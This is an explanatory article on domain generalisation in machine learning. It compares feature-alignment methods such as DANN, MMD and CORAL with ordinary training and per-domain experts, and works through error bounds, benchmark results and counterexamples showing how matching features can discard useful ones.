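# Domain generalisation: matching features across domains or training experts for each domain

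## Predicting in a domain that was not in the training data

Domain generalisation is the problem of training a model on data from several sources, called domains, so that it predicts well on data from a domain that was not in the training data. A domain can be a style of picture, a hospital or a camera position. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), a benchmark study of models that combine several types of input, uses domains such as kitchens with different layouts and lighting, a motor running at different speeds, and speakers of different languages.

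A model that does well on new examples from familiar domains often does much worse in unfamiliar ones. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) measured this drop with pictures from camera traps, the heat- or motion-triggered cameras that biologists leave at fixed spots in the wild. They trained a classifier on animal pictures from ten locations. It got 19 per cent of pictures wrong at those locations on other days, and 41 per cent wrong at nine new locations in the same region with the same species.

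### Domains, representations and ordinary training

Formally, a domain is a joint probability distribution P(X, Y) over inputs X, such as images, and labels Y, such as "dog" or "fish", so two domains can differ in what the images look like or in which labels go with them. The training data come from the source domains. Researchers then test the model on a target domain, which it has not seen in training.

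*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) follows common practice and splits the predictor into two parts. A network φ turns each input X into a vector Z = φ(X), called the representation, and a classifier w (often just the last layer) predicts a label from Z. Most of the literature uses "feature" loosely to mean any property of the input that Z can encode, such as the outline of an animal or the colour behind it. Most methods start from a backbone, a network already trained on a large general collection of images, and continue training it on the source domains.

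The simplest way to do that is to ignore the domains. Put all the source examples in one pile and minimise the average error over the pile. With S source domains, n_d labelled examples in domain d, n examples in total, and a loss function ℓ that measures how wrong a single prediction is, the quantity to minimise is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{S}\sum_{i=1}^{n_d}\ell\big(w(\phi(x_i^d)),\,y_i^d\big)$$

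Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), or ordinary training, fits one network to the data from all the domains, and the network receives no information about which domain an example came from. Some versions average the loss within each domain first and then across domains, as in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2017), so that a large domain does not outweigh a small one. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) argues that shuffling the data together destroys information about how the data change from one source to the next, and that this information could reveal which patterns are stable.

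Domain generalisation is harder than domain adaptation, in which a method can use unlabelled examples from the target domain during training and adjust to them. In domain generalisation, no target data is available. Li and colleagues give a practical reason for studying the harder problem, which is that there may not be enough images of a sketch style or a rare school of painting to collect. Without target data, researchers have to assume that something about the source domains also holds in the target, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz stress that nobody can test this assumption in advance. Much of the disagreement in the field is about which assumption to make.

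### Three kinds of shift

Probability theory allows two ways of factoring a joint distribution, P(X, Y) = P(X)P(Y|X) = P(Y)P(X|Y), and the usual classification of shifts asks which factor changes. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, and Lemberger and Panico (2020), in *A Primer on Domain Adaptation*, both distinguish these:

- Covariate shift is a change in the inputs, P(X), while the link from input to label stays the same: a model trained on photographs receives sketches, but a picture of a dog still has the label "dog".
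- Label shift, or prior shift, is a change in how frequent the classes are, P(Y): coyotes make up most of the pictures at one camera trap and hardly any at the next.
- Concept shift is a change in the link between input and label, P(Y|X): the same symptoms indicate one disease in one population and a different disease in another.

*Domain Generalization in Machine Learning Models for Wireless Communications* (2023) adds a change in P(X|Y), the appearance of the inputs within one class. Sketched dogs look different from photographed dogs even if dogs are equally common in both collections. This is the relevant change for methods that match features separately within each class.

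Real domains usually differ in several factors at once. In the camera-trap pictures, both the background and the mix of species vary between locations. Beery and colleagues checked whether the species mix could explain the rise in error and thought it probably could not, since the overall class frequencies at the familiar and new locations were similar. They also cropped each picture to the animal, which removed most of the background, and error fell to 8 per cent at familiar locations and 20 per cent at new ones. The background therefore accounts for a good deal of the error, but after cropping the error was still more than twice as high at new locations. Lighting, camera type and viewing angle also differ between locations, and cropping does not remove those differences.

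Concept shift can occur for a single feature of an image without occurring for the image as a whole. A competent person labels a dog "dog" on a lawn or on a beach, so P(Y|X) stays the same. But the probability that the animal is a dog, given only that there is sand in the picture, may be very different in two collections of photographs. That difference will harm the predictions of a network that has learned to rely on sand.

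### The dog, the fish and the sea

*Exploiting Domain-Specific Features to Enhance Domain Generalization* (Bui, Tran and colleagues, 2021) illustrates most of the dispute with the task of telling dogs from fish, given two source domains, sketches and photographs. Both domains show the animal's shape, but only the photographs show a background, which predicts the label well because the dog is in a house and the fish is in the sea.

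Whether the model should use the background depends on the target domain. If the target consists of paintings from children's books, in which fish swim in blue water and dogs lie by the fire, the background helps, especially where the painted animal is hard to make out. If the target consists of holiday photographs of dogs playing in the surf, a model that relies on the background will confidently label the dogs as fish.

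The background of a photograph can help a classifier recognise an object, but it can also mislead it. Bui and colleagues note that in commonly used datasets, photographs of beds tend to show bedrooms and photographs of bicycles tend to show streets, and there is no obvious reason to discard such clues. However, when Beery and colleagues tested a commercial image recogniser on a photograph of a cow in an Alpine pasture, it returned "cow" with 99 per cent confidence. For a cow on a beach, its five most confident labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal.

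This example can be used to distinguish three kinds of feature. A stable feature has the same link to the label in every domain, including the target, as the animal's shape roughly does. A spurious feature predicts the label in some source domains but misleads in the target. An informative domain-specific feature also varies between domains, either in how often it occurs or in how strongly it predicts the label, but it still helps in the target. The sea is spurious if the target is the surf photographs and informative if the target is the children's books.

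The sketches and photographs in the training set are identical in the two cases. Spurious features and informative domain-specific features can therefore look exactly alike in training, because the difference between them depends on data that nobody has seen yet. Bui and colleagues, who want to keep the background, concede that it is not guaranteed to be relevant in the target domain. Arjovsky and colleagues, who want to drop it, treat variation between source domains as a warning sign. If 80 per cent of cows stand on grass in one source domain and 90 per cent in another, they would discard the link between grass and cows because it varies, even though it is strong. But such variation is also part of what makes a feature domain-specific in the helpful sense, so it cannot by itself show that a feature is spurious, and whether the source domains contain any better evidence is disputed.

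### Hiding one domain at a time

Researchers simulate an unseen domain with the leave-one-domain-out test. They take a dataset with several domains, hide one, train on the rest and measure accuracy on the hidden one. They repeat this until each domain has been hidden once, then report the average accuracy. For instance, *Frustratingly Simple Domain Generalization via Image Stylization* (2020) trains on three of four domains (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches), tests on the fourth, and reports the accuracy on each domain and the mean.

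Average accuracy can obscure large differences between domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz averaged 85.7 per cent on those same four domains, using ordinary training and a backbone already trained on ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled images. Their accuracy was 97.8 per cent when photographs were the hidden domain, but only about 78 per cent when cartoons were. Maximising the average is also an easier goal than the one Arjovsky and colleagues set, which is to minimise the error in the worst domain that could arise.

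Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation, despite its similar name, is a separate procedure for choosing a method's settings, such as the learning rate. It holds out each source domain in turn to see which settings do best. It uses only source data, and the test on the target domain comes afterwards.

Five image datasets recur in the literature:

- PACS, from Li and colleagues, has 9,991 images of seven classes (dogs are among them, fish are not) in four domains: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches.
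- OfficeHome, from *Deep Hashing Network for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2017), has about 15,500 images of 65 kinds of everyday object, as art, as clip art, as product pictures without a background and as ordinary photographs.
- TerraIncognita consists of the camera-trap pictures of Beery and colleagues, with each location as a domain; the version that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz use has four locations, ten classes and 24,788 images.
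- DomainNet, which Peng, Huang and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, is by far the largest, with nearly 600,000 images of 345 classes in six domains: clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings by players of an online game, photographs and sketches.
- Colored MNIST, from Arjovsky and colleagues, is an artificial dataset of handwritten digits in which the colour of the digit predicts the label in the source domains and predicts the opposite label in the target.

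Colored MNIST is a dataset of handwritten digits to which a known spurious feature, colour, was added deliberately. The digits 0 to 4 have one label and the digits 5 to 9 another, but a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, so the shape of the digit predicts the label correctly only 75 per cent of the time. Each digit is coloured red or green, and the colour agrees with the label in 80 per cent of cases in one source domain, 90 per cent in the other, and 10 per cent in the target. A rule that used colour alone would be right 85 per cent of the time in training, better than any rule based on shape, but only 10 per cent of the time in the target. Ordinary training produced nearly that rule. It scored 87.4 per cent on the source domains and 17.1 per cent on the target, where guessing would score 50 per cent. The same training on uncoloured digits scored 73.0 per cent on the target.

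Colored MNIST was built so that the correlation between color and label reverses between domains. In the other four datasets, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz observe, the domain changes what the images look like but probably not which label is correct for a given image. Colored MNIST therefore shows that a spurious feature can ruin ordinary training, but not how often real domains contain a feature that reverses so completely. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also have doubts about how realistic some of the other datasets are.

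### What to do about the sea

Anyone who designs a method for this problem must choose among four ways of treating features like the sea in the fish photographs.

One approach is to remove features that are specific to a domain. Feature alignment (unrelated to aligning AI systems with human intentions) trains the representation so that its distribution is the same in every source domain. The sea appears in photographs but never in sketches, so a representation that matches across the two cannot encode it. The model then avoids errors caused by the sea in pictures of dogs in the surf, but it also can't use the sea as a clue in the children's books, where it would have helped.

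The opposite approach is to keep domain-specific features by training an expert for each source domain, or for each group of similar domains, and combining the experts' predictions. The expert trained on photographs still uses the sea as a cue. How much this helps or hurts in a new domain depends on how much weight that expert receives. In a mixture of experts, a component called the router sets this weight.

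Hybrid methods combine feature matching with domain-specific training. Bui and colleagues train one part of the representation to be the same across domains and another part to differ between them, and the classifier uses both.

The remaining position is that ordinary training on the pooled data, with a strong backbone and careful tuning, does as well as matching, experts or any other more elaborate method. On this view, the sea needs no special treatment. The network will use it as far as it reduces the average error over the source domains, and there is not yet evidence that methods designed to improve on this do so.

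## The case for making features look the same in every domain

The case for feature alignment is easiest to see in medicine, where a model often has to work in a place that contributed no training data. *Representation via Representations* (Deng, Ding and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an algorithm that predicts whether a tumour will recur. A research hospital trains it on local patients, and it typically does worse at a second hospital, which treats different people and collects its data differently. The two hospitals can pool their data, but there will always be a third, perhaps small and remote, whose patients are not included.

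Deng and colleagues assume that some signal predicts well in all these populations, even if it is not the best predictor in any one of them. To find it, they train a representation that reveals as little as possible about which hospital a patient came from, so that the algorithm has to "disregard the idiosyncratic in favor of the universal". They took the method from fairness research, which uses it to hide a sensitive attribute such as sex or race, rather than the domain, from a classifier.

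Supporters of feature alignment accept that it gives up clues like the sea in the fish photographs. In return, they can cite a mathematical bound on the error in a new domain.

### A bound on the error in a new domain

Ben-David and colleagues published the bound in 2010 for domain adaptation, with one source domain and one target. Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching*, state it as follows. For any classifier h in a set H of classifiers that output 0 or 1,

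$$R_{\text{target}}(h)\;\le\;R_{\text{source}}(h)+d_{H\Delta H}(\text{source},\text{target})+\lambda$$

R is the error rate, and λ is the lowest total error (source error plus target error) that any single classifier in H can achieve. The middle term measures how different the inputs of the two domains are. For two distributions P and Q, the divergence is

$$d_{H}(P,Q)=2\,\sup_{\eta\in H}\big|\Pr_{P}[\eta(x)=1]-\Pr_{Q}[\eta(x)=1]\big|$$

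This means finding the classifier η that best tells the two domains apart. If the best one outputs 1 for 90 per cent of photographs and 20 per cent of sketches, the divergence is 2 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 1.4. The divergence is 0 if no classifier in the set can separate the domains at all and 2 if one separates them perfectly. In the bound, η comes from a slightly different set, HΔH, in which each classifier outputs 1 exactly where a given pair of classifiers in H disagree.

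The proof is short. Let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. In the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. The divergence limits how much more often they disagree in the target than in the source. In the source they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which happens at most R_source(h) + R_source(h*) of the time. Adding these up gives the source error of h, the divergence, and the two errors of h*, which sum to λ. (The argument needs only half the divergence, so the bound as stated is a little loose.)

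Training cannot change the divergence between the distributions of raw images. But if the classifier works on a representation Z = φ(X), the relevant divergence is between the distributions of Z, and training can change φ. Estimating this divergence takes no class labels, only a second classifier that predicts the domain. If that classifier has error rate e on equal numbers of examples from each domain, the estimate is 2(1 − 2e). In the example above, it gets 10 per cent of photographs and 20 per cent of sketches wrong, so e is 15 per cent and the estimate is again 1.4.

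The bound therefore suggests keeping the source error low and making the domains hard to tell apart. This approach leaves out λ, which nobody can measure without labels from the target domain. It relies on λ staying small, but matching the features can make λ larger.

### Unseen domains near a mixture of the sources

Domain generalisation has no target data to compare with the source, so Albuquerque and colleagues compare the source domains with each other. A mixture of these domains might draw 30 per cent of its pictures from the sketches and 70 per cent from the photographs. If no two source domains have a divergence greater than ε, then no two mixtures of them do either. This is because the divergence between two mixtures is a weighted average of the divergences between pairs of sources, and an average cannot exceed the largest value in it.

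Now take an unseen domain U, and let γ be its divergence from the nearest mixture, which uses weights π_i. Albuquerque and colleagues prove that

$$R_{U}(h)\;\le\;\sum_{i}\pi_i R_i(h)+\gamma+\varepsilon+\text{(difference in labelling rules)}$$

The last term is zero under covariate shift, when the correct label for a given input is the same in every domain. If U is a mixture of the sources, γ is also zero, leaving only the source errors and ε, both of which training can reduce. The weights π_i depend on the unseen domain, so the classifier needs a low error in every source domain, not just a low average.

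Few real targets are mixtures in this sense. A collection of watercolours is not a mixture of photographs and sketches, even if each watercolour looks like something between the two, because a mixture takes whole pictures from each source rather than blending them. So γ is usually above zero, and no method can reduce it directly without target data. Albuquerque and colleagues argue that an encoder which has learned to filter out the differences between source domains may also filter out those of a new domain. They tested this on PACS, where their method matched most pairs of source domains better than ordinary training did, except when photographs were the domain hidden during training. In most cases, the estimated divergence between the hidden domain and the sources also fell.

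More source domains should also help, since a larger collection is more likely to have a mixture close to the target. Deng and colleagues support this with a theorem about domains drawn at random from a finite population. As the number of training domains grows, the penalty their method minimises approaches a quantity that is smallest exactly when the representation has the same distribution in every domain of the population. The usual benchmarks have two to five source domains, which is far from that limit.

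Matching inputs across domains does not correct differences in class frequencies, known as label shift. *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (2026) extends the divergence analysis to joint distributions of inputs and labels, so that it also covers label shift.

### Training against a domain classifier

The best-known way of shrinking the divergence is domain-adversarial training, or DANN, which Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues published in 2016 for domain adaptation. It adds a domain classifier D to the usual encoder φ and label classifier w. For domain generalisation, one training step goes like this:

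1. Take a batch of labelled examples from every source domain and compute the representation Z of each.
2. Predict the class from Z with w, and the domain from the same Z with D.
3. Update w to reduce the label error, and D to reduce the domain error.
4. Update φ to reduce the label error but to increase the domain error.

A gradient reversal layer between φ and D makes the fourth step easy. On the way forward, it passes Z on unchanged. On the way back it multiplies the gradient of the domain loss by −α, so that a change to φ which would have helped the domain classifier becomes one that hinders it. The whole procedure looks for

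$$\min_{\phi,\,w}\;\max_{D}\;\;L_{\text{label}}(w,\phi)-\alpha\,L_{\text{domain}}(D,\phi)$$

Ideally, training ends with a domain classifier that does no better than guessing. An encoder that mapped every image to the same point would also achieve this, but the label loss rules it out. The classifier's failure doesn't prove that the feature distributions match, because the classifier may be too weak to find the difference.

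The number α sets how much weight feature matching gets in training. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) reproduces the schedule of Ganin and colleagues, α = 2/(1 + e^(−10p)) − 1, where p is the fraction of training completed. This makes α 0 at the start, 0.46 after a tenth of training and 0.99 at the halfway point, so the encoder learns mainly from the labels at first and is pushed to hide the domain later.

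Adversarial training is often unstable. Albuquerque and colleagues found that with gradient reversal, convergence depended heavily on the settings. Their own version alternates the updates and uses one domain classifier per source domain to separate that domain from the rest. It also passes Z through a random projection first, to make the classifiers' task harder.

On PACS, with an older backbone called AlexNet, this version averaged 73.6 per cent accuracy, against 71.6 for ordinary training. On VLCS, a benchmark that combines four collections of photographs, the figures were 75.9 and 74.9. However, both comparisons use each model's best accuracy on the hidden domain, which nobody could know in practice. When the source loss alone was used to decide when to stop training, the method's PACS average fell to 68.8 per cent.

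Albuquerque and colleagues' experiment with brain recordings is better evidence. The task was to classify a person's emotional state as positive, neutral or negative, and each of 15 people counted as a domain. With models chosen using source data alone, matching raised accuracy on unseen people from 52.0 to 55.8 per cent. The researchers expected the link between signal and label to differ from person to person, so matching helped in a setting where the simplest version of their bound does not apply.

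### Comparing the distributions directly

Other methods avoid the second classifier and compute the difference between domains with a formula. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) starts from a kernel k, a function that scores how similar two representations are. A common choice is k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The squared discrepancy between domains A and B is

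$$\text{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(a,a')+\mathbb{E}\,k(b,b')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(a,b)$$

where a and a′ are random examples from A, and b and b′ from B. It is the average similarity within A plus the average similarity within B, minus twice the average similarity across the two. Suppose that the representation is a single number, 0 for every photograph and 1 for every sketch. With σ = 1 the similarity is 1 within each domain and 0.61 across them, so the squared discrepancy is about 0.79. With this kernel, it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Training adds the discrepancy for each pair of source domains to the label loss and minimises the total.

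CORAL, short for correlation alignment, is simpler still. Sun and Saenko brought it to deep networks in *Deep CORAL* (2016). It compares only the covariance matrices of the features, that is, how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. If C_A and C_B are these matrices in two domains and d is the number of features, the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{4d^2}\,\|C_A-C_B\|_F^2$$

where the double bars mean that one squares every entry of the difference and adds them up. Take two uncorrelated features with variances 4 and 1 in photographs, and 1 and 1 in sketches. The matrices are diag(4, 1) and diag(1, 1), and they differ only in the first entry, by 3. The squared difference is 9, and 4d² is 16, so the penalty is 9/16 = 0.5625. To reduce it, training has to change the encoder so that the first feature varies about equally in the two domains.

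The covariance penalty does not change if every feature is ten units higher in photographs than in sketches, so implementations often match the means as well. Even then, CORAL's penalty can be zero for two different distributions. Dong, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization*, give the example of a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 and a uniform distribution between −√3 and √3, which has the same mean and variance.

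Dong and colleagues also prove that batches are generally too small for full matching. If the number of dimensions in the representation exceeds the batch size plus one, infinitely many domains are consistent with the same batch. Representations commonly have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, while a batch may hold a few dozen examples per domain. They therefore match one dimension at a time, sorting each feature's values within each domain and pulling values of the same rank towards each other. This captures more than the mean and variance, but it ignores how the features vary together, which CORAL was designed to match.

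### Matching within each class

In their basic forms, DANN, MMD and CORAL perform marginal alignment, which means they match the overall distribution of Z across domains without regard to labels. This fails when class proportions differ between domains. Suppose that 80 per cent of the photographs show dogs but only 20 per cent of the sketches do. If Z has the same distribution in both domains, any classifier that uses Z predicts "dog" equally often in both, so it must make many mistakes in at least one of them.

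Class-conditional alignment fixes this by matching the distribution of Z separately within each class. The features of photographed dogs should match those of sketched dogs, and likewise for fish, but the proportion of dogs can differ between the two domains. The method needs class labels in every domain it matches. This is an obstacle in domain adaptation, where the target has no labels, but in domain generalisation all the source data are labelled.

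CIDDG, a 2018 method also known as class-conditional DANN, trains a separate domain classifier for each class. In its developers' tests on PACS, with stopping rules that used only source data, it averaged 68.9 per cent, almost the same as the 68.8 per cent Albuquerque and colleagues got with marginal matching. One practical difficulty is that each classifier has few examples to learn from. With five source domains, DomainNet's 345 classes make 1,725 combinations of class and domain, and most batches will contain no examples of most of them.

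### Colored MNIST with the colour reversed

Colored MNIST is a good test of methods meant to remove misleading features, because we know that the misleading feature is colour. In *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2022) ran fourteen existing methods on it, choosing each method's settings using only held-out data from the source domains. They also built a similar test from CelebA, a dataset of photographs of celebrities' faces, in which the model has to detect whether a person is smiling and the misleading feature is a necktie. The table shows accuracy, in per cent, when the link between the misleading feature and the correct label is reversed in the target.

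| Method | Colored MNIST | Smiles and neckties |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10.0 | 21.1 |
| DANN | 10.0 | 21.8 |
| CORAL | 9.9 | 22.1 |
| MMD | 9.9 | 22.5 |
| Class-conditional DANN | 10.2 | 22.5 |

On the reversed digits, all five methods scored about the same as a rule based on colour alone, and none of the matching methods gave a useful improvement.

In this dataset, colour agrees with the label more often in one source domain than in the other, but the two labels are about equally common, so about half the digits in each domain are red and half are green. A representation that contains only the colour therefore already has the same distribution in both domains, and the marginal matching methods DANN, MMD and CORAL do not penalise it.

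A model that minimises the source error and matches the marginals perfectly should even drop the shape and keep the colour. Shape agrees with the label 75 per cent of the time in both domains, while colour agrees with it 80 per cent of the time in the first and 90 per cent in the second. Shape and colour therefore agree with each other in 65 per cent of the digits in the first domain and 70 per cent in the second. This means a representation with both features differs a little between domains, while one with either feature alone does not. The model can keep only one of them, and colour predicts the source labels better.

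Perfect class-conditional matching would exclude colour and allow shape. Among digits with the same label, the share with that label's usual colour differs between the domains, while the link between shape and label is the same in both. The difference in colour is small, however. Someone who knew a digit's label and colour could name its source domain correctly only 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing, while using colour raises accuracy on the source domains by ten percentage points.

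Model selection also favoured colour, since a model that relies on it does well on held-out source data. Li, Wu and colleagues tested how much this mattered by building a balanced validation set from the same source data. They trained a network to predict the domain from an image and its label, so that it learned what varies between domains within a class. Then they paired each image with the image from the other class that was most similar in those features. A red digit from one class is paired with a red digit from the other, so colour no longer helps to predict the label.

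Choosing models on the balanced set raised accuracy on the reversed digits to 30.7 per cent for ordinary training, 33.2 for CORAL and 45.9 for class-conditional DANN. The last figure varied a great deal between runs, but the order fits the idea that only matching within classes can counter reliance on colour. When Li, Wu and colleagues balanced the training batches as well, colour was no longer predictive in training, so matching had nothing to add. Ordinary training reached 69.7 per cent, and both matching methods scored slightly lower (68.0 and 66.4).

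### How much the representation reveals about the domain

Dong and colleagues accept that matching representations alone fails on Colored MNIST, and they defend distribution matching in a modified form. Their theory uses mutual information, I(Z; D), which measures how much the representation Z reveals about the domain D. It is zero exactly when Z has the same distribution in every domain. Let L be the classifier's average loss over all domains, M the largest possible loss, and L* the lowest average loss that any classifier could achieve from Z. The probability that the loss on the target exceeds the average by t or more then satisfies

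$$\Pr\{L_{\text{target}}-L\ge t\}\;\le\;\frac{M}{t\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{I(Z;D)}+\frac{2}{t}L^{*}$$

If the representation reveals little about the domain and almost determines the label, the error in a new domain is unlikely to be far above average. Suppose the loss is the error rate (so M = 1), I(Z; D) is 0.01 and L* is zero. The chance that the target error is at least 20 percentage points above average is then at most 35 per cent. If L* is 0.05, the limit rises to 85 per cent. On Colored MNIST, where a quarter of the labels are random, a representation that contains only the shape has L* = 0.25, and the bound gives no useful limit on the chance of any excess below 50 points.

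I(Z; D) covers all domains, including unseen ones, so in practice one has to estimate it from the source domains. Dong and colleagues show that this estimate is reliable when the learned parameters depend little on any particular source domain. To reduce this dependence, they match gradients as well as representations. A gradient shows how to change the parameters to reduce the loss on a batch. If photographs and sketches produce very different gradients, the model is about to learn something specific to one of them. Colour in Colored MNIST is an example, because it predicts the label better in one source domain than in the other. Dong and colleagues conclude that neither kind of matching is enough alone, and that earlier methods failed because they used only one.

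Their combined method, IDM, averaged 72.0 per cent on Colored MNIST over the three possible choices of target, against 57.8 for ordinary training, 57.0 for DANN and 58.6 for CORAL. These figures are not comparable with the 10 per cent above, because they include the two easy targets and Dong and colleagues used target data to choose all the models. Over seven datasets, IDM averaged 71.2 per cent and ordinary training 68.7, but most of that gap comes from Colored MNIST. Over the other six, the averages are 71.1 and 70.5, and on TerraIncognita IDM was 0.2 points behind ordinary training. The experiments therefore support the theory where a dataset has a strong and known concept shift, but support it much less elsewhere.

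### Removing domain information once the model has learned it

Some recent methods look for domain-specific features inside a partly or fully trained network and suppress them. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* uses gradient reversal to make CLIP, a large model pretrained on images and captions, unlearn DomainNet. A domain classifier learns to distinguish CLIP's encodings of DomainNet images from its encodings of random noise, and the reversed gradient makes the two sets of encodings more alike. At the same time, a second loss on a different set of captioned images preserves CLIP's general abilities.

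Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning During Training*, repeatedly remove domain-specific features while the model is still learning. They argue that existing methods discourage these features but cannot correct a model that has begun to rely on them. After each pass through the data, their procedure identifies training examples that make the model more complex without helping it generalise much, and the network channels whose behaviour varies most between source domains. It then uses gradient ascent, changing the parameters in the direction that increases the loss, to remove the domain-specific features and leave the shared ones in place. Zhao and colleagues added this procedure to fifteen existing methods on seven benchmarks and report that the largest average gain in accuracy was 3.0 per cent.

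*DSP-Reg* (2026) measures how much the gradient of each parameter varies across the source domains. It treats the parameters with the most variation as sensitive to the domain and adds a penalty that makes the model rely more on the others. Like Zhao and colleagues' procedure, it treats variation between source domains as a reason to suppress a feature, so both methods would tend to suppress the sea even where it helps.

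## How matching features across domains can throw away useful ones

An encoder that maps every image to the same point matches all domains perfectly, even within each class, whether the match is measured with a domain classifier, MMD or any other distance. It is useless because the label classifier receives the same vector for a dog as for a fish. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) start from this case in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* and acknowledge that the label loss rules out such an encoder. They then prove that a perfect match together with a low source error does not guarantee a low target error.

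Their work, like much of the theory in this area, concerns domain adaptation, where a method can match the source to the target itself. In domain generalisation, a method can match only the source domains, which all have labels, and the match may or may not extend to the target. This difference makes some objections much weaker, but it also rules out some of the replies to them.

### Two domains that match but have opposite labels

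In the counterexample of Zhao and colleagues, each input is a single number. Source inputs lie evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −1/2 and label 0 below. Target inputs lie evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 3/2 and label 0 above. One simple rule classifies both domains without error: answer 1 between −1/2 and 3/2, and 0 everywhere else. Now take the encoder

$$g(x)=\begin{cases}x+1 & \text{if } x\le 0\\ x-1 & \text{if } x>0\end{cases}$$

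It moves the source one unit to the right and the target one unit to the left, so that both lie evenly between 0 and 1 and match perfectly. But the source input −0.2, which has label 1, and the target input 1.8, which has label 0, both land on 0.8. The same happens at every other point. Above 1/2, the correct label is 1 in the source and 0 in the target, and below 1/2 it is the other way round. Whatever a classifier h answers at a given point, it is right in one domain and wrong in the other. Since the two domains are equally dense there, the errors always add up to

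$$\varepsilon_S(h\circ g)+\varepsilon_T(h\circ g)=1$$

A classifier with a source error of 30 per cent has a target error of 70 per cent, and one that makes no source errors gets every target example wrong. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues still holds, but only because λ, the lowest combined source and target error that any single classifier can achieve, has risen from 0 to 1.

The encoder preserves the information about the label in each domain, so anyone who had target labels could fit a perfect classifier to the encoded target data. But after encoding, the same features no longer correspond to the same labels in both domains, so no single classifier works for both.

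A different encoder would avoid the problem. It still sends source inputs to x + 1 but reflects target inputs to 2 − x. The two domains again match perfectly, and the label is now 1 above 1/2 in both. Both encoders allow a source error of zero and a divergence of zero, so the training objective does not favour the second.

If these two domains were both source domains, as they could be in domain generalisation, training would avoid the bad encoder, because a total error of 1 means an average error of 50 per cent on labelled training data, which is no better than guessing. Inputs from the unseen domain may still land among the features of the wrong class. Ordinary training carries the same risk, so the counterexample is not a reason to prefer it, but it does weaken one argument for matching. Albuquerque and colleagues found that training usually reduced the estimated divergence between the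 unseen domain and the sources, yet a smaller divergence is compatible with any error on that domain.

It also matters whether one assumes covariate shift for the raw inputs or for the features a network computes from them, because the assumption can hold for the inputs and fail for the features. Under covariate shift, the labelling term is zero both in the bound of Albuquerque and colleagues and in a similar bound that Zhao and colleagues derive for adaptation. In Zhao and colleagues' counterexample, one rule labels all the raw inputs correctly, yet after encoding, the two domains' rules disagree everywhere.

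### Errors forced by different class frequencies

In the counterexample, half of the inputs in each domain have label 1. When class frequencies differ between domains, marginal matching forces errors with any encoder, and Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound on these errors. The bound uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, D_JS. If a fair coin toss decides which of two distributions an example is drawn from, D_JS is the number of bits of information the example gives about the toss. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Its square root, d_JS, behaves like a distance, in that going from one distribution to another through a third is never shorter than going directly.

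Write Y for the true labels and Ŷ for the predictions. The proof goes from the source labels to the target labels by way of the predictions:

1. The distance between the true label distributions, d_JS(Y_S, Y_T), is at most the distance from the source labels to the source predictions, plus the distance from the source predictions to the target predictions, plus the distance from the target predictions to the target labels.
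2. The classifier computes its predictions from Z, and no computation can make two distributions easier to tell apart. The distance between the two sets of predictions is therefore at most d_JS(Z_S, Z_T).
3. Within one domain, the distance between labels and predictions is at most the square root of the error rate.

Together these give d_JS(Y_S, Y_T) ≤ d_JS(Z_S, Z_T) + √ε_S + √ε_T. If the labels differ at least as much as the features do, moving the feature term to the left, squaring both sides and using (a + b)² ≤ 2(a² + b²) leads to

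$$\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_T\;\ge\;\tfrac12\big(d_{JS}(Y_S,Y_T)-d_{JS}(Z_S,Z_T)\big)^2$$

Suppose that 90 per cent of the source pictures show dogs and only 10 per cent of the target pictures do. D_JS between the label distributions is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531, where 0.469 is the entropy in bits of a 90:10 split. With perfectly matched features, the source and target errors must add up to at least half of this divergence, about 0.27.

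A more direct argument gives a much higher figure. If the features match perfectly, the classifier predicts "dog" at the same rate p in both domains. Its source error is at least |0.9 − p| and its target error is at least |p − 0.1|, so its total error is at least 0.8. A classifier that makes no mistakes in the source must therefore get at least 80 per cent of the target wrong. The published bound is loose here, and looser still when the label shift is mild. With dogs at 60 per cent in one domain and 40 per cent in the other, it gives a total error of at least 1.5 per cent, while the direct argument gives at least 20 per cent. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound may not be the tightest, and note that it is zero for their own counterexample, where the errors add up to 1.

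The direct argument also shows how closely the features can match across domains before errors become unavoidable. If δ is the largest difference between the domains in the probability of any set of feature values, the total error is at least 0.8 − δ. A perfect classifier is therefore possible only if δ is 0.8 or more, which means that the features must leave the two domains easy to tell apart. Zhao and colleagues prove that giving each domain its own encoder does not help, because the argument depends only on the feature distributions.

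### Digits with unequal class frequencies

To test whether this matters in practice, Zhao and colleagues trained DANN, the adversarial method with gradient reversal, on three collections of digits. MNIST contains the handwritten digits from which Colored MNIST derives, USPS contains digits from American mail, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. The proportions of the ten digits differ between the collections. In all four source and target pairs tested, target accuracy rose quickly, peaked within ten iterations and then slowly declined, while source accuracy kept rising.

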